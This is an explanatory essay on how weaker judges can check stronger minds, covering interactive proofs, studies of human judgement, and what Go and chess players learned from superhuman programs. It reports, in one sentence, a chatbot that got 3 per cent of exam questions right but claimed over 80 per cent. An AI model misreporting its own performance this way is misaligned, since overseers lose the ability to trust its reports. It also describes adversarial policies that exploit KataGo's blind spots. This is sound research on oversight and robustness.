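The colour-blind man tested his sister with cards that had the right answer on the back, but he can also test her without written answers. He holds up two cards that look the same to him, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. He can check her answer because he knows whether he did. If the cards are different colours, she will be right every time, and if they are the same colour, she can only guess.

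Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A prover, which may have unlimited computing power, makes a claim, and a verifier with limited time asks it questions. The best-known example concerns graphs, which in this context are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs count as the same if you can rename the dots of one and get the other. A prover who claims that two graphs are the same can give the verifier a list of the new names, and she can check it line by line. It is harder to show that they are different, because the verifier would have to rule out every possible renaming, and 50 dots have about 3 × 10^64 of them. Cleverer methods exist, but she doesn't need to know any of them. She can do this instead:

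1. She tosses a coin where the prover can't see it, and picks graph A for heads or graph B for tails.
2. She renames the dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover tells her which graph she started with.
4. She compares the answer with her coin.

If the graphs really are different, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always work out which. If they are the same, any shuffled graph is just as likely to have come from A as from B. It contains no information about the coin, so the prover can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance that a prover with a false claim survives 20 rounds is

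(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million. More intelligence would not improve these odds. In an ordinary argument, by contrast, a cleverer speaker may be better at making a false claim sound true.

After 20 correct answers, the verifier has very good reason to believe that the graphs are different, but she doesn't know why they are. The prover hasn't pointed out any difference, such as a triangle that only one of them contains. She already knew all 20 answers, and they wouldn't convince a friend, who couldn't tell whether she had made them up. A machine-checked proof can similarly leave an expert confident that a result is true without knowing why. Impagliazzo told AFP that he would much rather his hypothesis had been refuted by a human who could explain the reasoning.

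### How far the method reaches

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can establish far more than differences between graphs. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, means that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every correct "yes" answer, but has only a tiny chance of convincing her of an incorrect one. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

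PSPACE contains everything in NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game in which every move fills an empty cell. A complete winning strategy has to include a response to every sequence of moves the opponent might make, so it could be far too long for anyone to read. The prover can still convince the verifier that such a strategy exists.

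Shamir built on a method that other researchers had just invented for checking a count, and the puzzle with three switches shows how it works. Call the switches a, b and c, and write 1 for on and 0 for off. The expression

(a + b − ab) × (b + c − bc)

equals 1 when a setting obeys both rules and 0 when it doesn't, so adding it up over all eight settings gives the true count, 5.

Suppose a dishonest prover says the count is 6. The verifier asks for a formula showing how the count depends on switch a. There are 2 good settings with a off and 3 with a on, so the correct formula is 2 + a. But its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so the prover has to give a different formula, such as 2 + 2a, whose values add up to 6.

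The verifier then picks a whole number at random from 0 to 999,999, say 7, and asks the prover to justify its formula's value when a is 7. No switch has a position 7, but the correct formula gives 9 there and the false one gives 16. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance that she picked a number where they agree is at most one in a million. If they disagree there, the prover has to defend another false claim, with one fewer switch. She does the same for b and c. By then there is nothing left to add up, so she works out the value herself by putting her three numbers into the original expression. If the prover lied about the count, its final claim will almost certainly differ from her value.

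Some of the formulas have curved graphs, which can cross more than once, so the verifier chooses from a wider range of numbers for larger puzzles. With 100 switches she needs only 100 rounds, while counting directly would mean checking 2^100 settings.

A theorem from 2020, MIP* = RE, shows that a verifier can check any true claim that a particular computer program will eventually stop, even though Turing's work implies that no computer can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The verifier does this by questioning two provers that can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles, whose measurements can agree in ways that no plan made in advance could reproduce.

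### What the verifier has to get right

These theorems apply only to claims stated exactly. The researchers who studied the Swedish trip proved that it was the shortest on their mathematical map, but not that it would be the quickest to drive. The claim "This medicine is safe" is even harder to turn into a statement about graphs or polynomials. If the verifier lets the prover translate the claim, she may get a valid proof of something other than what she wanted to check.

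She also has to trust the protocol. She can study the mathematical argument for it in advance, but a mistake in her software could make her accept a false claim. And the prover must not be able to predict her random choices. In the graph test, a prover that could see the coin would pass every round. In the test with switches, she can announce each number, but only after the prover has committed to a formula.

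The prover may have difficulties too. An AI system might correctly judge that the first player wins a game of Hex but be unable to do the enormous calculation that Shamir's method requires of an honest prover. AI debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, is partly an attempt to apply similar ideas to less exact claims and less powerful provers.

### Charlesworth's theorem

The verifier doesn't have to understand the prover. Charlesworth (2019) concludes in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* that human thought could never fully comprehend human thought, but full comprehension requires much more than verification. His standard for comprehension comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that a person doesn't really understand something until after teaching it to a computer. By this standard, we would fully understand how people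 answer questions only if we could write and comprehend a program that gave the same answers.

The logician Kurt Gödel argued in 1951 that either no computer program can match the human mind, or there are truths of arithmetic that the mind can't establish. But he assumed that people reason only by formal rules and never make mistakes. His argument fails without the assumption about mistakes, because in the kind of formal system he had in mind, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, even 0 = 1. People contradict themselves fairly often without concluding that 0 = 1.

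Charlesworth avoids both assumptions by considering only the answers a person gives, right or wrong. Her first answer to each question counts, and she gets no outside help. He proves that either no program can reproduce all her answers, or she cannot correctly answer a particular question about whether some program ever stops, or both.

The reasoning is similar to Turing's. Suppose a program reproduces all of Anna's answers. A programmer can use it to write another program, called Contrary, which works out how Anna would answer the question "Does Contrary ever stop?" and then does the opposite, running for ever if she would say that it stops and stopping if she would say that it runs for ever. If she would never answer, Contrary runs for ever, and she has still failed to give the right answer.

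The theorem fits real people better than Gödel's argument does, because it allows Anna to make any number of mistakes. It fits less well in that it assumes she has one fixed answer to each question, even those nobody will ever ask her, while her actual answer may depend on how tired she is or what she has just read. She may also be unable to read the question, which has to include the program that imitates her. If that program took up 50 terabytes, the estimate given earlier for what a brain's connections could store, reading it at 10 bits per second would take more than a million years. Charlesworth points out that the theorem is true even of a rock, which never answers anything, and Anna might fail for much the same reason.

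He also considers whether people's answers might depend on genuine randomness in the brain. If they do, no program could reproduce them exactly, and he concludes that nobody could fully comprehend the person. This is a very strict standard, since we understand a fair coin well enough even though we can't predict how it will land.

Other people may be able to answer the question that Anna cannot answer correctly. Her friend Ben can find out what she would say and give the opposite answer. Charlesworth extends the theorem to any finite group of people working without outside help, so if the group included everybody, there would be no outsider to ask. But he accepts that Anna might agree with the correct statement if someone asked her whether it was true or false. She could even explain how the program works and why her official answer is bound to be wrong, so she would understand a good deal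 in the ordinary sense.

The same theorem would apply to a superhuman AI, so it gives no reason to think that human minds are more limited than others. Charlesworth remarks that it might not be surprising if a group of people couldn't understand an AI superior to them, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. His result about understanding an AI concerns one that accurately imitates the group.

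## How well people judge those cleverer than themselves

A verifier can test a prover only if she has an exact question to ask, and people who judge each other's intelligence rarely have one. An interviewer, for example, listens to each candidate talk for half an hour and forms an impression. Psychologists have tested how accurate such impressions are by asking people to rate the intelligence of strangers who had already taken intelligence tests.

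### One-minute impressions

*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German study by Christoph Heine and three other psychologists. They had 198 people watch 50 one-minute videos of strangers reading out a weather report, describing something they had recently enjoyed, explaining what "symmetry" means or acting in a short role-play. After each video, the raters judged the stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale. The raters also took the same three intelligence tests as the people in the videos.

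Raters tended to be more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at perceiving emotions, or more satisfied with their lives. Gender, empathy, openness and social curiosity made no difference. The accurate raters paid attention to how clearly a person spoke, their vocabulary, and what they said. Anyone can hear mumbling, but judging an explanation of symmetry requires knowing what symmetry is, which may be part of why the more intelligent raters did better.

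The more intelligent raters had only a small advantage. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, an online discussion of the study, puts the correlation between a rater's intelligence and her accuracy at about 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If intelligence and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of any two raters would be the more accurate about 57 times in 100. The correlation doesn't measure how accurate either of them was. The relation might be stronger among the general public, because 72 per cent of the raters were university students, who probably differ less in intelligence than people at large. Many were studying psychology and may have known what to listen for.

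Schade (2022), in *When More is not Better*, re-analysed job interview ratings by 146 South African managers to see whether more intelligence always makes a rater more accurate. Accuracy rose with intelligence in a straight line. Schade found no sign that very clever interviewers did worse than moderately clever ones, as they might if they found it harder to get candidates to talk. Several earlier studies also found cleverer raters more accurate, but some found no relation, and one from 1987 found the cleverest raters less accurate than those in the middle. Schade's sample may also be too small to reveal a slight curve.

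### Seeing a better answer and not noticing

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported what happened when people saw work that was better than their own. They gave students a grammar test and asked them what percentage of the other students they had outperformed. They then showed students from the top and bottom quarters how other people had answered, and asked again. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, gives the average estimates:

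| Students and what they estimated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter, grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Top quarter, test score | 69.5 | 79.7 |
| Bottom quarter, grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| Bottom quarter, test score | 60.5 | 65.4 |

On average, students in the bottom quarter of any test outperform only about 12 per cent of the others. These students had now seen what other people wrote, and most other people had done better than they had. But neither of their estimates changed by more than chance could explain, and their estimate of their test score went up. The top students raised both estimates, because they had wrongly assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did. They also judged other people's grammar much more accurately than the bottom quarter. Other researchers later found something similar among medical students who watched videos of each other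 conducting interviews. The best students raised their ratings of themselves, while the worst didn't change theirs.

Dunning's explanation is that in many subjects, judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. Some children think 33 − 17 is 24, because they always take the smaller digit in each column from the larger. A child who does this, and then sees 16 on her neighbour's page, will think her neighbour has made a mistake. She has followed her rule carefully, so she has no reason to suspect her own answer.

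Adults do the same with harder problems. In one puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. Dunning and a colleague looked at people who had treated ten puzzles of this kind in exactly the same way. Of these, 28 got every puzzle right and 8 got every puzzle wrong. On average, those who got them all right thought they had solved 8.9 of the ten, and those who got them all wrong thought they had solved 8.3.

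A short lesson can help people recognise their own mistakes. Before training, the bottom quarter of students on these puzzles placed themselves at the 55th percentile, when they were at the 12th. After 20 minutes of instruction in how to solve such puzzles, they lowered their estimate of the score they had already got by 19 points. Their teacher was a third party who knew the answers. If only the stronger mind knows the answers, the weaker one has to learn from the mind it is trying to judge.

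People also notice better work when checking it is easier than producing it. Dunning and another colleague had students play Boggle, a game of finding words in a four-by-four grid of letters. On average, the students thought they had missed about 18 words, but they had missed 154. After seeing the full list, they rated their own ability lower, and in a later study they bet less money on beating another student. Anyone who can read can check the listed words against the grid, but a student who doesn't know a rule of grammar has no similar way to check somebody else's sentence.

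Debating is closer to grammar than to Boggle, in that weak debaters often don't notice when they are losing. At one college tournament, debaters in the bottom quarter thought they were winning nearly 60 per cent of their matches but won only 22 per cent, even though they had listened closely to their opponents. Researchers face a similar difficulty when they ask people to judge debates between AI models.

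The students at the bottom were not necessarily unintelligent. Dunning told Scientific American that the effect is "not about general stupidity", and that very clever people can be blind to gaps in their own sense of humour or social skills. His experiments measured skill at particular tasks, while Heine and his colleagues measured general intelligence, so the two kinds of study support each other only weakly.

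### The statistical criticism

Critics argue that much of the Dunning–Kruger effect comes from the way researchers measure it. In Social Science Space's *Unskilled But Aware* (2023), the mathematician Eric Gaze describes how he and his colleagues simulated 1,154 people, giving each a random test score and a random estimate of the percentage of the group they had outperformed. The bottom quarter had outperformed 12.5 per cent of the group on average, but their estimates averaged 50 per cent. They seemed to overrate themselves by 37.5 percentage points, even though their estimates were random.

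When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one are usually closer to average on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning gave 45 students a logic test, and the bottom quarter thought they had done better than 62 per cent of the others, an overestimate of 49.5 points. Guessing their rank at random would produce 37.5 of those points. People's common belief that they are better than average could account for the other 12.

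Gaze concludes that people are fairly good at judging their own ability. His simulation shows that Kruger and Dunning's graph would look much the same if strong and weak students were equally bad at judging themselves. It can't support his conclusion, because the imaginary people in it knew nothing about their own ability. Gaze has better evidence from a 25-question science test on which students rated each of their own answers. Nearly 80 per cent of the bottom quarter estimated their ability reasonably well, and only 16.5 per cent overrated it by a significant amount.

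Dunning replies that calling the effect regression renames it without explaining why people's estimates are so loosely related to their scores. One possible reason is that tests are imprecise, so the bottom quarter includes some able students who had a bad day. He and his colleagues corrected for this, and the overestimates hardly changed. They also offered students $100 for guessing their own score exactly. Nobody won the money, and the offer made the guesses no more accurate.

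Other critics found that on difficult tasks everyone gives a low estimate, so the weak students look accurate and the strong ones look mistaken. Dunning objects that they mostly used trivia questions, where people can often tell that they don't know the answer. He adds that weak students also overestimate how many questions they got right, which doesn't require comparison with others. On the logic test, the bottom quarter got 10 questions out of 20 right and thought they had got 14. But the top quarter, who got 17 right, also thought they had got 14, so they underestimated themselves by nearly as much. There is good evidence that weak students overrate themselves, but the evidence that they are much worse than other people at judging themselves is disputed.

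This dispute is about how people rate themselves, so it matters less for how they rate others. A student judging someone else's grammar doesn't estimate her own rank, so neither regression in self-estimates nor a high opinion of herself can explain why weak students judged less accurately. The same is true of Heine's study. The experiment in which students saw other people's answers does use self-ratings, but the relevant result is how those ratings changed. Inflated first estimates can't explain why the bottom quarter failed to lower theirs, since their estimates had the most room to come down.

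### Less accurate, or blind above their own level

Weaker judges may be less accurate because they make more mistakes about everybody, or because they can't tell apart people who are better than they are. Suppose six people have true levels from 1 to 6, and that Dora and Ed, who are both at level 3, rate them:

| True level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
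| Ed's rating | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Dora judges people perfectly up to her own level but can't recognise when someone is above it, so she takes the person at level 6 for an equal. Ed confuses people at neighbouring levels throughout the scale, but he can see that the top two are well above him. The correlation between rating and true level is 0.83 for both, so a study that gives each rater a single accuracy score wouldn't show this difference.

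The difference matters when people pool their opinions. If a hundred raters each made small random mistakes like Ed's, the mistakes would mostly cancel out and the average would put all six people in the right order, whereas a hundred raters like Dora would do no better than one.

Dunning (2015) thinks that people have something like Dora's problem, which he calls the problem of the "flawed evaluator" in *On Identifying Human Capital*. Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognise genius in others as well as incompetence in themselves. He and Jeremy Cone call the failure to recognise superior knowledge the Cassandra quandary, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed.

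A question about astronomy shows how this could happen. Patton and Dunning (2026) report in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* that Americans are about 80 per cent sure of their answer when asked in which season the Earth is closest to the sun. Only 15 per cent give the right answer, which for the United States is winter. If people judged an astronomer by comparing her answer with their own, 85 per cent of them would think she was wrong. Taking a majority vote among more people would make things worse. A random panel of five would side with her less than 3 per cent of the time. Dunning likewise concludes that the "wisdom of crowds" misleads when too few people can identify the best idea.

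Certainty isn't a reliable sign of being right, even in experts. The John Templeton Foundation describes experiments in which Yuhan Han and Dunning quizzed experts in climate science, statistics and investment. The experts were right more often than other people, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong. So if the astronomer tries to win her listeners over by sounding certain, they would do better to look the answer up.

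A judge can also fail to recognise the best people even when they are not above her own level. If a marker makes random mistakes, they can only lower a perfect score and raise a score of zero, so she will underrate the best people and overrate the worst, however clever she is.

To find out whether people fail to see differences in ability above their own level, researchers could ask raters which of two targets is cleverer, choosing some raters who are abler than both targets and others who are less able than both. If the weaker raters did much worse than the stronger ones on this pair, but just as well on pairs below their own level, they would be like Dora. Heine's study partly meets these requirements, because raters and targets took the same tests. But if the 50 targets were typical of the population, only about eight would be above a rater with an IQ of 115.

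None of the results from Hedrih, Schade, or Kruger and Dunning include this comparison, so they don't show that accuracy falls specifically for people above the rater. They show that weaker judges are somewhat less accurate, which we would expect just as much if most people were like Ed. Schade's straight line counts slightly against a ceiling, since raters with a ceiling should stop improving once they are cleverer than everyone they are rating. But the managers were rating interviews, and a candidate can interview well without being especially clever.

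### Much larger gaps

Even if researchers found such a ceiling among people, we could infer little from it about judging a mind far outside the human range. A child who grows 6 centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten would be over three metres tall at 40 if she kept growing at that rate. Extending a trend from a few hundred students and managers to a machine would be just as risky. IQ scores don't even provide a scale for doing so, because they describe a person's place among other people. With eight billion people, we would expect the highest score to be about 195, and a higher number would have no clear meaning.

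The clues that work for people may also fail for machines. Clear speech and a good vocabulary are signs of intelligence in people partly because we all have similar brains and learn to talk in similar ways. A language model can write fluently about something that has no meaning. Dunning asked his university's version of ChatGPT what people mean by "eat the taco upside down", a phrase he had just made up. It answered, among other things, that this can be a metaphor for looking at familiar things in a new way. He also mentions an exam of 2,500 specialist questions on which, in April 2025, the weakest chatbot got 3 per cent right but reported getting more than 80 per cent. Models have improved enormously since then, but a rater who went by articulation and vocabulary would have badly overrated that chatbot. She might also underrate a program that writes clumsily but proves new theorems.

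In one respect a larger gap should be easier to judge. Heine's raters had a minute to distinguish between adults who were often quite similar, whereas anyone can tell an adult from a five-year-old faster than that. Overconfidence also matters less as the gap grows. Dunning describes a recent study in which chess players thought, on average, that their ratings understated their true ability by as much as 180 points. A player who makes that mistake might think she is as good as somebody rated 180 points higher, although by the Elo formula she would score only about 0.26 points a game against him. But the club player who was 2,100 points below the best programs could take 180 points off that gap and still expect to lose every game.

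## What chess and Go players learned from superhuman programs

A player who loses every game to a program knows that it is stronger, but she may not know what it does better. Go professionals faced this problem in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 19 lines in each direction, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professionals usually avoided such moves because they let the opponent take too much territory along the side. One English-language commentator found the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room for a while and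 then took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022).

Opinions changed quickly. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost all five of his games against AlphaGo the previous October, was puzzled by the move at first but soon called it beautiful. After losing the game, Lee said that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played "a near perfect game", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues*. In his commentary for the American Go Association, the American professional Michael Redmond had found nothing original in AlphaGo's play in the first game. Before the match ended, he was talking about a revolution in how people understand Go, as an AlphaGo researcher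 recalled in an interview with the University of Toronto.

The result of the game was weak evidence that move 37 was good. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, so it might well have won this game without the move, or even in spite of it. The move's strangeness wasn't evidence either, since beginners often play moves that no professional would choose. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had also rated at one chance in ten thousand. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but "could have been" creative, and AlphaGo's victory didn't settle which it was.

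Professionals had better evidence that move 37 was good because they could study how the stone worked with the others as the game went on. As Vinge's principle would lead us to expect, they couldn't have predicted the move, but they knew enough about Go to appreciate it afterwards. The weak students who learned nothing from seeing better grammar answers than their own lacked the equivalent knowledge of grammar.

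In December 2019, the Go-analysis service AI Sensei examined the game with KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same move as AlphaGo. KataGo's training resembles AlphaGo's, so the two programs may share some misjudgements, but their agreement makes it much less likely that move 37 was a blunder that went unpunished.

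### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Appreciating one brilliant move is easier than learning to find others like it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether leading chess players could learn to find such moves. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Its neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, which it uses to suggest moves. Its search then explores the positions those moves could lead to.

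McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found that many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network. Schut and her colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't use. They fed the network positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games, and compared how much the numbers it computed varied. In one late layer, these numbers varied in 8,269 independent ways for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from human games. This suggested that the layer might contain the concepts they wanted, so they searched it and one other late layer.

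The researchers looked for patterns in the numbers AlphaZero's network uses to describe a position, to explain why it preferred one plan to another. Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers. The plan AlphaZero prefers leads to (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 2), while a plan it rejects leads to (4, 1, 0) and then (1, 2, 3). Only the second number is higher in the preferred plan at both steps, so it might represent something that AlphaZero plays to increase. The real lists had as many as 16,384 numbers, and a computer searched them for the simplest weighted combination that stayed higher throughout the preferred plan. For plans that avoid something, it searched for a combination that stayed lower.

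Most of the patterns were useless for teaching, either because players already knew them or because they applied to only one position. The researchers therefore put them through two filters.

The first test was whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the answers. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from these. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

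The second filter tested whether each concept was new to people. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's pattern from patterns typical of human games, and then from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

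Four grandmasters then took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first looked for the best move without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but with no explanation in words and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

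| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match the scores. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, attacking a knight to tempt Black into driving the bishop away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which justifies the apparently wasted move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the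 pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

Four players are too few for firm conclusions, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had no effect, and rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least eight rises among the ten concepts that changed would still be about one in 18. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, although the researchers randomly chose which to use before and after the lesson.

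The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers tended to be odd, quiet moves, and looked for more of them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters search for unobvious moves all the time. The researchers could have tested this by having a second group of grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games and then take the same final test. They made this comparison with the program they used as a pupil, but not with people.

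The study also leaves unclear how much the players understood. They solved new puzzles, which is half of what understanding requires, and their comments show that they could explain the purpose of particular moves. But nobody asked them what the puzzles on one concept had in common, which Schut and colleagues also found hard to put into words. The players may have learned to recognise a concept without being able to describe it, as a wine taster can learn to pick out wines from one village without being able to say how. The study provides some evidence that people can learn from a program far above their level, but little evidence about ideas they can't learn, because the first filter had removed anything too hard to teach to a weaker program.

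### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after the move the professional played and after the move KataGo would have played. The quality of a move is

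100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move),

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 51, the player scores 97.

They measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in earlier recorded games, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game with its first new sequence on move 10 scored 50, and one with its first on move 25 scored 35.

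The quality of professional Go play had barely changed in 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017, and players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before then, the first new move in a game had been worse than the other moves, by an average of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning. Afterwards the other moves improved by about 0.6 points and the new ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an extra 0.6 points a move could add up to something like 18 points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

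Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorising would not help:

- About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves had still improved.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players had also improved between moves 21 and 50, where they could hardly have memorised the best reply.
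- When an opponent departed from the program's preferred move, and so from any sequence a player might have learned by heart, the player's next move was still better than it would have been before 2016.

The researchers tested the rise in novelty in similar ways. New moves came earlier in the game even when they differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a move copied from one of those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

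These tests make it very unlikely that professionals were only reciting sequences. They are less good at distinguishing understanding from memory of many smaller patterns. Go players learn standard ways of playing in one corner, and they can use them even when the whole position is new. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice could still be copied from a program, since it might be KataGo's second choice or another program's first. Because KataGo scored the moves, players who had learned its mistakes would seem to have improved. We would need to hear players explain their moves to know how much they understood.

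*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. In one study, Korean professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while their colleagues with access did. Something else about military service could have held them back, though. In another study the paper describes, younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

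The change looks less dramatic over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and focuses mainly on the first two moves. Players' choices changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. Openings changed far more in the early twentieth century. This is compatible with Shin's results, because players can get better at handling an opening without choosing a different one.

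Beheim also observes that programs trained without any human games arrived at much the same openings as people. So people had found many of the best ideas over several centuries without a stronger player to teach them. He thinks AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916, but not necessarily to those in 2016. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a similar finding, that human moves had been growing closer to those of such a program over 300 years of games, with a steep rise in similarity from 2017.

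### How people beat superhuman programs

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It won without playing Go well in the ordinary sense. It let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and lost all the stones in it.

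KataGo could still lose to the adversary when given more time to search, even with ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the strategy. Playing without a computer's help, he won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developers tried to repair this weakness by adding positions from these games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers retrained their adversary against the December 2023 version of KataGo and won 65 per cent of the games. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added examples of the new attack to the training, and the researchers adapted the adversary again. It won 56 per cent of its games against the version from that May, even though KataGo searched much more than in the previous test. The extra training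 helped, since both adversaries won less often than the original had against an unprepared KataGo. But each repair left some form of the weakness, in positions that people find easy to handle.

KataGo is still far stronger than any human in ordinary games. A long record of victories is evidence of how a program plays in the kinds of position that came up in those games, but an opponent looking for a weakness can steer towards other kinds. Suppose a program fails badly in a position that arises by accident once in a million games. Someone who watches 10,000 ordinary games has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this, while an opponent who knows how to set up the position may see it in every game.

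A chess club player who watches a program beat the world champion ten times can conclude that it is better than the champion at the kind of chess champions play, but she shouldn't conclude that it would beat everyone or that it understands everything about the game that she does. Before relying on it against people who want it to fail, she would want to know whether anyone had seriously tried to make it fail, and how.

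The flaw also affects the use of KataGo to judge moves. It probably matters little for Shin's results, because these huge rings are rare in professional games and would seldom appear within the first 60 moves. But a student who trusted KataGo's assessment of such a ring would learn something false, even though KataGo could beat her in any normal game.

### Why games are easier to judge

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and players agree about who has won. A Go player who doubts a program's advice can set up the position and play it out against the program several times in an afternoon. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether an idea is useful in chess than in science or medicine, and partly because centuries of play and writing have left a good record of what people already knew.

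A doctor who doubts a program's advice has a harder task than a chess or Go player. Suppose the program recommends an unusual drug to prevent heart attacks. She may have to wait ten years to see whether a patient has one, and if he doesn't, he might have been fine without the drug. She can't go back and give him the usual drug instead to compare. She and the patient may also disagree about how much tiredness is worth accepting for a lower risk. Even Go involves some disagreement about goals. Beheim points out that the programs aim only to win, while many players also value elegance and excitement.

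The same features helped researchers find KataGo's weakness. Their adversary program could play it many times, each game gave an immediate result, and losing hurt no one. Researchers could not test a medical program this way on real patients, because its mistakes could kill them.

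## AI-written proofs that mathematicians struggle to understand

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced proofs of several famous conjectures. Some of these proofs were written in a form that let a computer check every step, and the check left little doubt that the results were right. But mathematicians who tried to read the proofs often learned very little from them.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

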